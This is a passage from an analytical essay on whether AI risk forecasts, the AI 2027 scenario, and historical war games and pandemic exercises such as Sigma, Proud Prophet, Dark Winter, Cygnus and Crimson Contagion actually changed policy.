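AI models can now make these forecasts. One matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. In a separate contest, described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. A coalition could therefore ask for a new forecast every morning, at little cost. It is less clear whether opponents would accept an AI as a neutral judge. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), four leading models gave a median of 6 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2050, compared with the experts' 2 per cent, and their individual answers ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have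 a stake in the subject. Coalitions also need conditional forecasts, about what a policy would change, more than any other kind, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the open problems.

### AI 2027, a forecast in the form of a story

The AI Futures Project took a different approach in April 2025, when it published a single story of the next few years. The team based *AI 2027* on trends, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and war games. In the story, AI fully automates coding and then develops into superintelligence over the course of 2027. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. In 2021 he had written a similar story about the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what followed. (Astral Codex Ten's author, Scott Alexander, helped to write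 *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

A story can reach people who would never read a table of median forecasts. US Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read this one. A story also explains how one event leads to another, which is what Haas thought governments want from specialists. But it can follow only one path, however uncertain its authors are, and vivid writing can make that path seem likelier than it is.

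In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measures that could be quantified was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that rate, the 21 months from *AI 2027*'s publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become 51, so superintelligence would develop between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected it to take somewhat longer, because growth in computing power and research staff should slow.

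This test is more forgiving than a Brier score, since a forecast earns partial credit if the event comes late. Averaging the results differently would have given a more flattering 75 or 84 per cent, but the authors considered that method worse.

The main criticism has been that the story moves too fast. Before publication, forecasters from the company FutureSearch studied the models behind it and built their own. They concluded that AI able to outperform human programmers would take longer to arrive because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. The 65 per cent figure suggests they were at least partly right.

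The AI Futures Project attributes part of the shortfall to a bad starting estimate. It had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools could slow experienced developers down. In comments on its grading, the project says the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had assumed for the beginning of the year. On this view, the scenario started too far ahead, which is a smaller mistake than getting the direction wrong. But the mistake concerned the number that matters most to the plot, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. Other measures were closer, and one author told Second Thoughts that the leading companies' revenue was running ahead of the prediction.

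The disagreement then narrowed, before partly widening again. During 2025 three of the authors shifted to later dates, closer to FutureSearch's, but in early 2026 Kokotajlo and another author, Eli Lifland, returned to earlier ones. After a year, FutureSearch found many of the story's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Outsiders could follow these changes because both groups had published their dates and reasons. But the groups were already on good terms and had worked through the models together in one room in Berkeley. It would be more impressive if a published forecast narrowed disagreement between an AI company and a regulator.

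### Agreement without a shared probability

Forecasting has so far been much better at showing where people disagree than at reducing the disagreement. The tournament is fairly strong evidence that months of written debate do not bring experts and superforecasters together on AI risk, and the smaller study suggests the format was not the only reason. Forecasts in LEAP did converge modestly, but progress in AI explains this better than persuasion does.

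Members of a coalition can act together without agreeing on the probability of extinction. They need an event that most of them consider likely enough to prepare for and that would change what nearly all of them are willing to do. The catastrophes in the tournament are poor candidates, since the sceptics think they are very unlikely and nobody could organise a response afterwards. An event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is a much better candidate. LEAP's experts gave it a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050. They also gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which implies a chance of roughly 15 per cent within five years, higher than that of some emergencies most governments already prepare for.

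The institute asked its participants for probabilities but not for commitments. An organiser could add a step for commitments in an afternoon. Worried and sceptical participants would each list what they would support the morning after such an event, before anyone knows which company's model was involved. They would then compare the lists and sign whatever appears on both.

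## What did war games change in nuclear policy?

The Cuban missile crisis was the closest the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war. Two months later, in December 1962, the United States proposed a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, and the two countries had it working by the following August. Some admirers of war games give part of the credit to games that American officials had played about Berlin in 1961. Other nuclear games are also said to have influenced policy. Historians can check these claims against archives because the games are old enough, but nobody can yet do this for most exercises about AI.

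### Berlin and the hotline

Nine days after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, Paul Nitze, who ran the Pentagon's office for international security, invited senior colleagues to spend a weekend playing out the crisis (Nitze, 1961, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*). RAND prepared the game, using a design that the economist Thomas Schelling had worked out with two colleagues at MIT and Harvard. Nitze thought it would be very damaging if anyone misinterpreted the event, so he gave it the cover title "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

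A Soviet team and an American team, each with up to four people, wrote their strategies at the same time. Each strategy had to cover the team's immediate moves, the replies it expected, and how it would respond to each reply. A control team then carried both strategies forward to a later moment and added events that neither side controlled. Each team received its own version of the new situation, because the two sides would have different intelligence. After four rounds in two days, the teams were to read each other's papers, judge separately how the crisis would probably have ended, and discuss the experience together.

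The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* records that officials from the White House, State Department and Defense Department played from 8 to 11 September, and that a second game followed at the end of the month. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at the Hoover Institution, says the first game ended close to the status quo, with some conventional fighting but no nuclear war, and that both sides thought they had won. Players later said they drew directly on its lessons during the Cuban missile crisis. This is some evidence that a weekend's game can still influence people a year later. But the players were looking back after a much more frightening experience, and they may have given the game too much credit.

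The claim that Schelling's war games led to the hotline is weaker. O'Neill's Harvard obituary, *Schelling provided a new way of looking at nuclear strategy, climate change*, credits Schelling with the idea. Bangor Daily News' *Thomas C. Schelling, Nobel Prize-winning game theorist, dies at 95* (2016) says only that he was "reportedly among" the advisers who recommended it. Neither statement is about his games. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) dates the first, unsuccessful proposal to 1958 at the latest, at least three years before the Berlin games, so the idea cannot have come from them.

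Miller attributes the hotline agreement to the missile crisis, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Moscow accepted the American proposal on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June. The games may still have helped a little. Nitze's plan stressed how hard it is to convey intentions through actions and to read an enemy's, and officials who had struggled with this at Camp David may have more readily seen the value of a direct line. To show that the games did more, someone would have to find a memo in which a player linked these difficulties to the need for a direct line before the crisis made that need obvious.

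The hotline was the first bilateral US-Soviet arms control agreement, but it has not always reduced tensions. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the two leaders exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier threatened military action, and President Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

### Sigma

The Sigma games on Vietnam had better players and gave a better warning than most war games, but the war went ahead anyway. The Pentagon ran them from 1962 to 1967. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that each one took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. Players included the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Curtis LeMay of the air force. The organisers wanted the games to cover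 diplomacy, intelligence and economics as much as fighting, according to the Hoover Institution.

The games had similar results, with the American team repeatedly bombing North Vietnam and the North carrying on. After the 1962 game, the team playing the communist side said it had been trying to win, even if that took years, while the American team seemed to be trying not to lose. Schneider says in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* that the first of the two 1964 games pointed to a war of several years with more than 500,000 American soldiers, a number the real deployment passed in 1968. The organisers found something very similar when they ran the game again that September, and warned that the government would need strong support from Congress and the public.

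John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball asked his boss, Dean Rusk, in writing why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent game had shown that they did not work. This is much better evidence than a recollection, because Ball wrote it at the time and mentioned the game. The United States still began sustained bombing of the North in March 1965.

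One reason may be that Johnson never heard about the games. Schneider and Ganz have found no sign that the results went further than Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. In the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, the political scientist Reid Pauly explains that Johnson relied on informal Tuesday lunches with people he trusted. Pauly adds that McNamara controlled what reached the White House from the Joint Chiefs, the military leaders to whom the war-gaming office reported.

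But several powerful people did know the results and rejected them. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage, and Bundy also objected.

LeMay was wrong about Vietnam, but he had a point about the method. The umpires decided how much the bombing achieved, so a game could not demonstrate that bombing would fail. Repeating the game with new players guards against a fluke or an odd group, but not against an assumption the umpires make every time. Ball therefore claimed too much in his memo. His argument would have been stronger, and harder for LeMay to dismiss as bad umpiring, if he had said that the American strategy depended on bombing breaking the North's will, that experienced umpires doubted it would, and that the strategy's supporters should have to produce some evidence before the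 first raid.

### Proud Prophet

Schelling had also wanted to run a superpower crisis game for the Kennedy administration, but McNamara opposed it. He got his chance two decades later, when he proposed one to Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, in the US Army War College journal War Room, describes the game in detail. The game, called Proud Prophet, began on 13 June 1983, after a year and a half of preparation. Several hundred people played around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks, and Schelling directed the umpires.

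The game was meant to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. The American side used NATO's real doctrine and a modified version of the US plan for nuclear war. The Soviet side used Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the final American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger feared that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, or that the Soviets would find out.

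The scenario began with a biological attack on Bonn, then the West German capital, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. A Soviet invasion followed. When NATO's line began to break, Weinberger authorised a few low-yield nuclear artillery shells, expecting that limited use would persuade the Soviets to stop. The Soviets fired back. Both sides moved on to larger weapons while explaining themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger eventually ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and half a billion people died in the simulated war.

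Most of what outsiders know about Proud Prophet's effect on policy comes from Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, who later described it in his book *The Second Nuclear Age*. According to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out several strategic ideas, including the early use of nuclear weapons and "launch on warning", which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Phillip Karber, another main source, helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger during it. Both men know more about the game than almost anyone, but neither is an independent source on how important it was.

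The declassified records add little on this question. The Pentagon has released the after-action report but blacked out the findings and their consequences for policy. According to one surviving passage, signals that one side considers simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". This confirms that the players misread each other, but not that Weinberger changed any plans. NATO's official doctrine, which allowed for using nuclear weapons first, stayed in force until 1991, but Weinberger could have changed his mind or the secret plans without changing the doctrine. Comparing American war plans before and after the summer of 1983 would be a far better test than questioning more of the organisers.

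War Room also takes the result as a sign that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. That goes too far, because other Americans were playing the Soviets. The lesson about signals is better supported, because the two teams could not make their intentions clear even though they had similar training and spoke the same language. Real Soviet and American leaders would probably have done worse.

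Weinberger plausibly learned something important. He had an open question about strategy, played the game himself and needed nobody's permission to act on the result. Bracken has said elsewhere that Weinberger's main lesson was how badly prepared the government was for a crisis. That is a smaller claim, and easier to believe, than the claim that the game turned the United States away from limited nuclear war.

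### Would the players really have held back?

Proud Prophet's players kept escalating, but senior American officials who faced a possible nuclear war in earlier Cold War games generally decided not to launch nuclear attacks. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, studied declassified records of these games. Players feared retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better.

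These reasons are the most valuable part of the study. Ludvik (2019) points out in *Article Review 120* that leaders are already known to have held back in reality. It is much harder to establish why, because presidents rarely explain in writing why they did not start a nuclear war, whereas the players had to argue with their own team while somebody took notes. The reasons also matter for policy. If officials hold back mainly because conventional weapons are good enough, their restraint could disappear in a war they were losing, which is roughly how nuclear use began in Proud Prophet.

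The games are weaker evidence of how leaders would behave in a real crisis. Nobody dies if a player gets it wrong, and historians can study only the records that the government kept and released. The players may not even have been trying to act as leaders would. In his plan for the Berlin game, Nitze told the teams to explore what each side could do, and specifically not to predict or imitate what it would do. A game's design also affects how people play. RAND tried two kinds of nuclear game in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), players of one kind soon used nuclear weapons, while players of the other showed restraint. Seeing only one kind would have given an observer the wrong idea about the people at RAND. Researchers who run war games as experiments now vary the design on purpose.

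### Black Dawn and The Hague

Americans played the foreigners in all these games, but Black Dawn, an exercise about nuclear terrorism, brought several governments together in Brussels on 3 May 2004. It was part of a project whose stated aim was to create a "transnational coalition" to support and pay for securing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, starting in the former Soviet Union. CSIS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, both American organisations, ran it. The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn had founded the Initiative, a non-profit, three years earlier.

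About 55 people attended the exercise, according to CSIS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Black Dawn* (2004). They included Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, the head of Interpol, and senior officials from NATO and national governments. Participants did not play roles. In the first part, they were told that al-Qaeda had obtained highly enriched uranium, the material for a simple nuclear bomb, and discussed how to find it. In the second part of the scenario, a bomb exploded in Brussels, killing 40,000 people and injuring 300,000. Participants then learned that about 150 fuel assemblies were missing from a research reactor in Belarus, so a second bomb was possible. By then they could do little, and the organisers asked what they would wish they had done earlier. RAND's AGI exercises end in a similar way.

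The organisers also presented eight options, taken from a paper by their own project dated the same day, including removing the uranium from research reactors around the world and finding peaceful work for former weapons scientists. The participants broadly agreed and added others, such as stricter export controls. Such agreement is easy to reach, and although one of the questions for discussion was how to persuade governments to take these steps, the organisers' report mentions no government that promised money or a date. Russia was not on the list of participants, although five of the eight options would have needed its cooperation.

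Black Dawn reached people beyond its participants. Deutsche Welle reported the casualty figures, although it mistook the exercise for a war game between military staffs. Pierre Lellouche, a French member of parliament who had taken part, was chairing NATO's Parliamentary Assembly a year later. SpaceWar reports that he asked the Nuclear Threat Initiative to present the exercise there. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NATO's Black Dawn*, the organisers expected more than 300 representatives from NATO countries to see it in Ljubljana. Lellouche's invitation is the clearest effect of Black Dawn, because a participant used his position to bring the subject to other politicians.

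Black Dawn's influence on policy is much harder to see. Three weeks after the exercise, the United States announced the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which would remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors. This looks a lot like the first option on the list, but three weeks is a very short time to design an international programme, and according to the organisers' own report, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had plans for some of these reactors. Five days before the exercise, the UN Security Council had also ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. European governments were already moving in this direction, largely because of the attacks of September 2001 and the Madrid train bombings in March 2004. Black Dawn may have helped some of them move faster. Budgets from the following years could show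 whether the countries that sent someone to Brussels spent more than similar countries that did not.

At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, heads of government who had come to make commitments discussed a scenario themselves. Thirty-five countries signed a joint pledge at the summit to follow international guidelines on nuclear security more closely. The discussion is unlikely to have produced the pledge, because diplomats usually negotiate such texts for months before their leaders arrive. But it could have made leaders more willing to fund what they had pledged, and any evidence of that would be in spending and legislation after 2014.

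### Why some games had more influence

Bundy and LeMay took part in Sigma while the government was deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam, and the government bombed it anyway. A game can therefore fail to change policy even when the decision-makers play in person and a decision is pending, the two conditions often said to make a game matter. An important difference from Proud Prophet is that Weinberger and Vessey could drop an idea on their own authority, while Sigma's results had to reach Johnson through people who disliked them. It would help an organiser to know who would have to pass on a game's results and whether they would want to.

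A pending decision can even make a game less persuasive, because by then senior people have positions to defend. Weinberger was comparing several rival strategies when he approved Proud Prophet, but LeMay had made up his mind about airpower long before Sigma. Schneider and Ganz conclude that officials are likely to ignore, suppress or discredit games that go against what they already want. They see the same pattern in recent games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Unlike Sigma, many of these are public, and members of Congress have played in them. Yet by 2024 the United States had not increased its stock of munitions, and Taiwan had not significantly changed its defense plans. If Sigma had been public, Johnson would have heard its warning, but he might well have ignored it.

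These conditions are guesses based on a few famous cases. Hardly anyone writes about games that neither predicted nor changed anything, so we can't tell how many games met the same conditions and had no effect.

Whether a war game changes policy probably depends at least as much on what policymakers would have to give up as on who plays. The hotline didn't require either side to give up any weapons, yet Moscow agreed to it only after a near-disaster. Acting on Sigma would have meant abandoning a strategy that powerful officials had argued for in public and in private. Similarly, in AI policy, an emergency line to a company would require less of a concession than a promise to suspend its model.

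## What did exercises change in preparing for pandemics and cyberattacks?

Before COVID-19, the British and American governments ran large pandemic exercises that showed them much of what would go wrong, but they fixed little of it. Exercises ought to influence pandemic planning more easily than nuclear strategy, because nobody in government wants to run out of vaccine and officials who hear about a shortage rarely have a rival doctrine to defend. The main obstacles are money and attention. Cyber exercises have a somewhat better record, partly because real attacks followed soon after them.

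### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, who had just co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, played the president. James Woolsey played the director of the CIA, his former job, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Journalists from NBC, the BBC and the New York Times played reporters. The idea for the exercise came from John Hamre of CSIS, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, and a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University did much of the design. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that they wanted to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face after such an attack.

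The players held three meetings, which covered about two weeks of the story. *Dark Winter* (2001), the exercise's script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, says they got their information from briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips. At the first meeting they learned that doctors had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City. Cases soon appeared in Georgia and Pennsylvania too. The disease had been extinct in nature for more than 20 years, so somebody had almost certainly released it. The victims had caught it at least nine days earlier, and many had travelled since.

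Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of its victims and had no treatment, so it could be contained only by vaccination and isolation. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972 and had between 7 and 12 million doses for about 280 million people. A new production line would take at least two years. The players began by vaccinating people who had been in contact with the first victims, according to The Vindicator's *Dark Winter*. As the vaccine ran out, state and federal officials fought over the remaining doses and over restrictions on movement. Keating told the president that the governors would not let him "make our states leper colonies", as quoted in CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*. By the end, 16,000 people in 25 states had smallpox, and it had spread to 15 other countries, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's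 *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002).

The epidemic grew so fast because the designers assumed that each victim would infect ten others. The Center for Health Security defends this figure by pointing to European outbreaks in which a victim could infect 10 to 20 people, and to the lack of immunity in a modern, mobile population. Other researchers thought ten was far too high. Later in 2001, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used three in their model, and two British researchers, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, estimated between 3.5 and 6.

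The choice matters a great deal because the effect compounds. Suppose an attack infects 3,000 people and nobody does anything to stop the disease. The third round of new infections would then contain

3,000 × 10³ = 3,000,000 people if each victim infects ten others, or

3,000 × 3³ = 81,000 people if each infects three.

Dark Winter's players could not learn this from the game, just as Sigma's players could not learn whether bombing would work. Dark Winter correctly showed that the country had little vaccine and no quick way to make more, which was true however fast the disease spread. It is much weaker evidence that the shortage would decide the outcome.

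The order of events makes it doubtful that Dark Winter led the United States to buy enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, though the exercise's admirers sometimes credit it. The CDC had signed a contract for 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. In July 2001 Nunn told a House committee that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", but the government placed no large new order that summer. It ordered another 155 million doses in November, after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people. Meltzer and colleagues had concluded that about 40 million doses should be adequate, although they assumed a much smaller attack than Dark Winter's.

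The attacks explain the money and the hurry better than the exercise does, but they don't explain why the government spent so much of the money on smallpox. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and smallpox vaccine does not protect against it. Someone must already have made smallpox seem the obvious next danger, and Dark Winter's designers had helped to do this. One of them, Randall Larsen, has said that he briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney in September 2001. D. A. Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre, took charge of the government's new office for public health preparedness that autumn. Jerome Hauer, who had played the head of the federal emergency agency in the exercise, succeeded him.

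This looks like an example of Haas's theory, with frightened leaders turning to a network of specialists who already had an explanation and a remedy. But the network existed before the exercise. Henderson had warned about smallpox for years, and a defector had described the Soviet Union's smallpox weapons in the 1990s. Dark Winter probably made the warning more vivid and easier to pass on. A historian would need to find references to Dark Winter in the papers behind the November order to give it more credit.

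### Cygnus and Alice

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of Britain's readiness for pandemic flu. They came from the health department, 12 other government departments, the National Health Service, the devolved governments, local emergency forums and six prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Ministers and officials worked through it in four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

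The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024). Hospitals, social care and the services that handle bodies could not expand fast enough. Organisations had planned separately, and people relied on their memories of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 instead of consulting the plans. One lesson concerned how much support care homes would need if hospitals moved patients into them, a practice that became bitterly controversial in 2020. The report's main conclusion was that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

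The follow-up began quickly. In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, discussed pandemic flu with a subcommittee of the National Security Council, which ordered a programme of work. But nobody at the meeting referred to the main conclusion. The subcommittee never met again. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took over the programme, and its work plan left out three matters that the ministers had raised:

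- whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home
- how the response should differ between kinds of pandemic
- more radical ways to stop a virus from spreading

By August 2017 the official in charge of civil emergencies was warning about a lack of resources. The board missed its deadline of early 2018, then did not meet for a year from November 2018, when the government was preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. It next met on 23 January 2020. In June 2020, just after the first wave of COVID-19 had peaked, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

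Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because it seemed to show that the work was being done. When an organisation responds to an exercise by setting up a committee, a busy minister can easily mistake the committee for a solution.

Cygnus did have some effect. The board finished some work on excess deaths and drafted a bill of emergency powers, which officials adapted into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Work on the bill probably survived because a small team of lawyers could complete it without buying anything or persuading hospitals to change.

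An earlier exercise had simulated a disease closer to Covid-19. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a dangerous coronavirus, growing from three patients to 50. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing paper or the comparison.

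Britain did not carry out all the lessons of its exercises, and the exercises also left out measures it would need against COVID-19. Cygnus began with the virus already widespread, so players could not practise stopping it early. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown. If the government had carried out all 22 lessons from Cygnus, care homes and hospitals would probably have coped better, but it would still have had to invent much of its COVID-19 response in a hurry.

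South Korea had prepared for these tasks after its own MERS outbreak by building isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. The comparison with Britain, which only simulated a MERS outbreak and then filed the report, supports the view that events change policy more than exercises do. Yet an exercise seems to have helped South Korea too. Reuters reported that in December 2019 South Korean disease specialists had practised finding an unknown coronavirus in a family back from China, and that they used the resulting test method when real patients appeared a month later. The people in that exercise ran the laboratories, so they could use what they had learned without anyone else's approval.

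### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion, the American counterpart to Cygnus, came even closer to the pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran this series of exercises between January and August 2019. The final exercise took four days and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and coalition regions, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new flu virus out of China. It made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000 of them, according to a New York Times investigation that Pulse Uganda republished as *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*.

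The official account, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), lists specific problems. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to give tasks to other departments. The law did not count a flu pandemic as a major disaster, so the government's disaster fund would probably be unavailable. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately, and any delay would let other countries buy the available masks and medicines first. The United States could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines itself. HHS and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, used different computer systems and sent the White House separate briefings, and nobody was sure which was official.

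Most of this happened again within months. President Trump signed the first emergency package, of $8.3 billion, on 6 March 2020, more than six weeks after the first American case. Later that month the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA. States competed with each other and with foreign governments for masks.

The US government had much less time than Britain did. China first reported the disease four and a half months after the last exercise, too soon for any country to have built a mask industry. HuffPost, citing the Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The White House replied that it had acted, pointing to a September 2019 order on better flu vaccines. That order addressed one long-term problem in the report but didn't settle who was in charge, which the president could have done quickly.

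### No owner, no budget, no deadline

British and American officials failed to act for similar reasons. The simplest is that no one was clearly responsible. No one was assigned the 12 actions from Exercise Alice, and two departments shared the chair of the board that followed Cygnus. Robert Kadlec, who directed Crimson Contagion, asked the recipients of his report to work through its findings "collectively" and to update their plans as they agreed on solutions, but his covering letter didn't name anyone to do this or set a deadline. Kadlec's department could not have fixed the worst problems itself, because it needed authority over other departments, which only the White House could grant, and $10 billion, which only Congress could provide.

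The exercises also came with no money to fix the problems they found. Problems such as hospitals' inability to expand fast enough were expensive to fix, and the people who reported them did not control the budget. Work on Cygnus's lessons then had to compete for resources with more urgent work. The Cabinet Office had shifted resources in response to at least 32 emergencies since 2009, and preparations for a no-deal exit from the European Union took far more than most. That choice had some logic in 2019, because the exit had a set date and no one knew when a pandemic would come. The preparations also helped in 2020, because they had left the government with extra staff and larger stocks of medicines. But the Inquiry found that the board would have missed its deadline even without the exit preparations.

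Missing a deadline had no consequences because few outsiders knew about it. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have to care for vulnerable people, got the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. The association learned of Alice in 2022. HHS told readers to keep the Crimson Contagion report in a locked container, and released it only after a freedom of information request. This secrecy kept the findings from the people most likely to complain that nobody was acting on them. Officials have understandable reasons to be careful, and the National Academies list worries about liability among the barriers to useful after-action reports.

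The Inquiry's recommendations address all of these problems except funding. Governments should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan listing which body will take each step. The Inquiry also recommends a public archive, so that new staff can find out what their predecessors learned. The same problems had appeared repeatedly in British exercises between 2003 and 2016.

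RAND's exercises on AI have so far produced lists much like the one from Cygnus. The six priorities from the FlowGPT exercise, for example, have no deadlines or people assigned to deliver them. Before the players leave, an organiser could add columns for the person responsible, the cost and the date, and if none of the players can fill them in, the organiser invited the wrong people.

### Pegasus

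Britain held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic simulation ever, on three days in September and October 2025. It involved every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency forums, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). The invented disease was caused by an enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus began with the emergence of the disease and moved on to containment, then mitigation. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026.

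The design addresses several criticisms of Cygnus. The minister Baroness Anderson told the House of Lords that each phase had involved 6,000 professionals (Hansard, *Thursday 15th January 2026*, 2026). The organisers also consulted 2,000 members of the public through surveys and focus groups. Baroness Finn, from the opposition, objected that a few separate days cannot reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. She is right, but a government could hardly keep 6,000 people in an exercise for months.

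There are some signs of follow-up. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, published in March 2026, draws on early findings from Pegasus and is backed by about £1 billion for health protection. Officials had used the exercise to test a draft plan for a respiratory pandemic, and the strategy says they will revise the plan and adapt it to diseases that spread in other ways. CISA's second AI exercise also tested a draft playbook. Testing a draft is a good use of an exercise because someone is already responsible for the plan and waiting for corrections.

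But COVID-19 and the Inquiry should get most of the credit for the strategy. The government had promised a new strategy before Pegasus took place, and Pegasus came out of one of the Inquiry's recommendations. It is also too early to say that the problem of lost lessons is solved. The government promised the full report by winter 2026, about a year after the exercise's three main days, but the Inquiry wanted reports within three months of an exercise's end. Lord Scriven told the Lords that local forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. Ministers also passed over the Inquiry's most important recommendation, an independent body to oversee preparedness (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

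In November 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* found Britain still underprepared. It describes dozens of committees, strategies and action plans, most of which are not connected to the others. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) does at least link to a dashboard where the public can track their implementation, which did not exist for Cygnus.

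### When an exercise seems to come true

Publishing an exercise also has drawbacks. On 18 October 2019, ten weeks before the first reports of COVID-19, the Johns Hopkins centre, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201 in New York. Fifteen players from business, government and public health advised the world on a fictional pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. In the scenario, the virus passed from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million within 18 months. The organisers streamed the exercise online and published seven recommendations, mostly about cooperation between governments and companies.

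That left no time for the recommendations to change anything. Many people used the videos to claim that the organisers, and Bill Gates in particular, had known about the pandemic or planned it. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre explained that its exercise had not been a prediction. In one discussion, the players had considered how to counter false information in a pandemic, and conspiracy theorists treated this as further proof of a plot.

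The resemblance is not very surprising. Coronaviruses had caused two frightening outbreaks since 2002, so a competent designer in 2019 would consider one. Planners run many exercises on plausible diseases, and people remember the few that match a later outbreak. Similar coincidences will happen with exercises about AI.

An exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative held with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021 produced an even stranger match. In its scenario, terrorists released an engineered monkeypox virus in an invented country in May 2022. A real international outbreak of monkeypox, since renamed mpox, was discovered that same month. But the real virus was natural and killed a tiny proportion of the people it infected, while the invented one killed 271 million.

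The players in Munich wanted governments to agree in advance on triggers for early action, and to act on them even at the risk of a false alarm. No such agreement was in place a year later. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over mpox in July 2022, after countries had reported about 16,000 cases. A vaccine was available largely because the United States had paid to develop it as a safer smallpox vaccine, as part of its spending after the 2001 attacks. The organisers also proposed an international body to make biotechnology safer, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative launched one in 2024. It had been working on the idea before the exercise, so the players' support probably helped but was not decisive.

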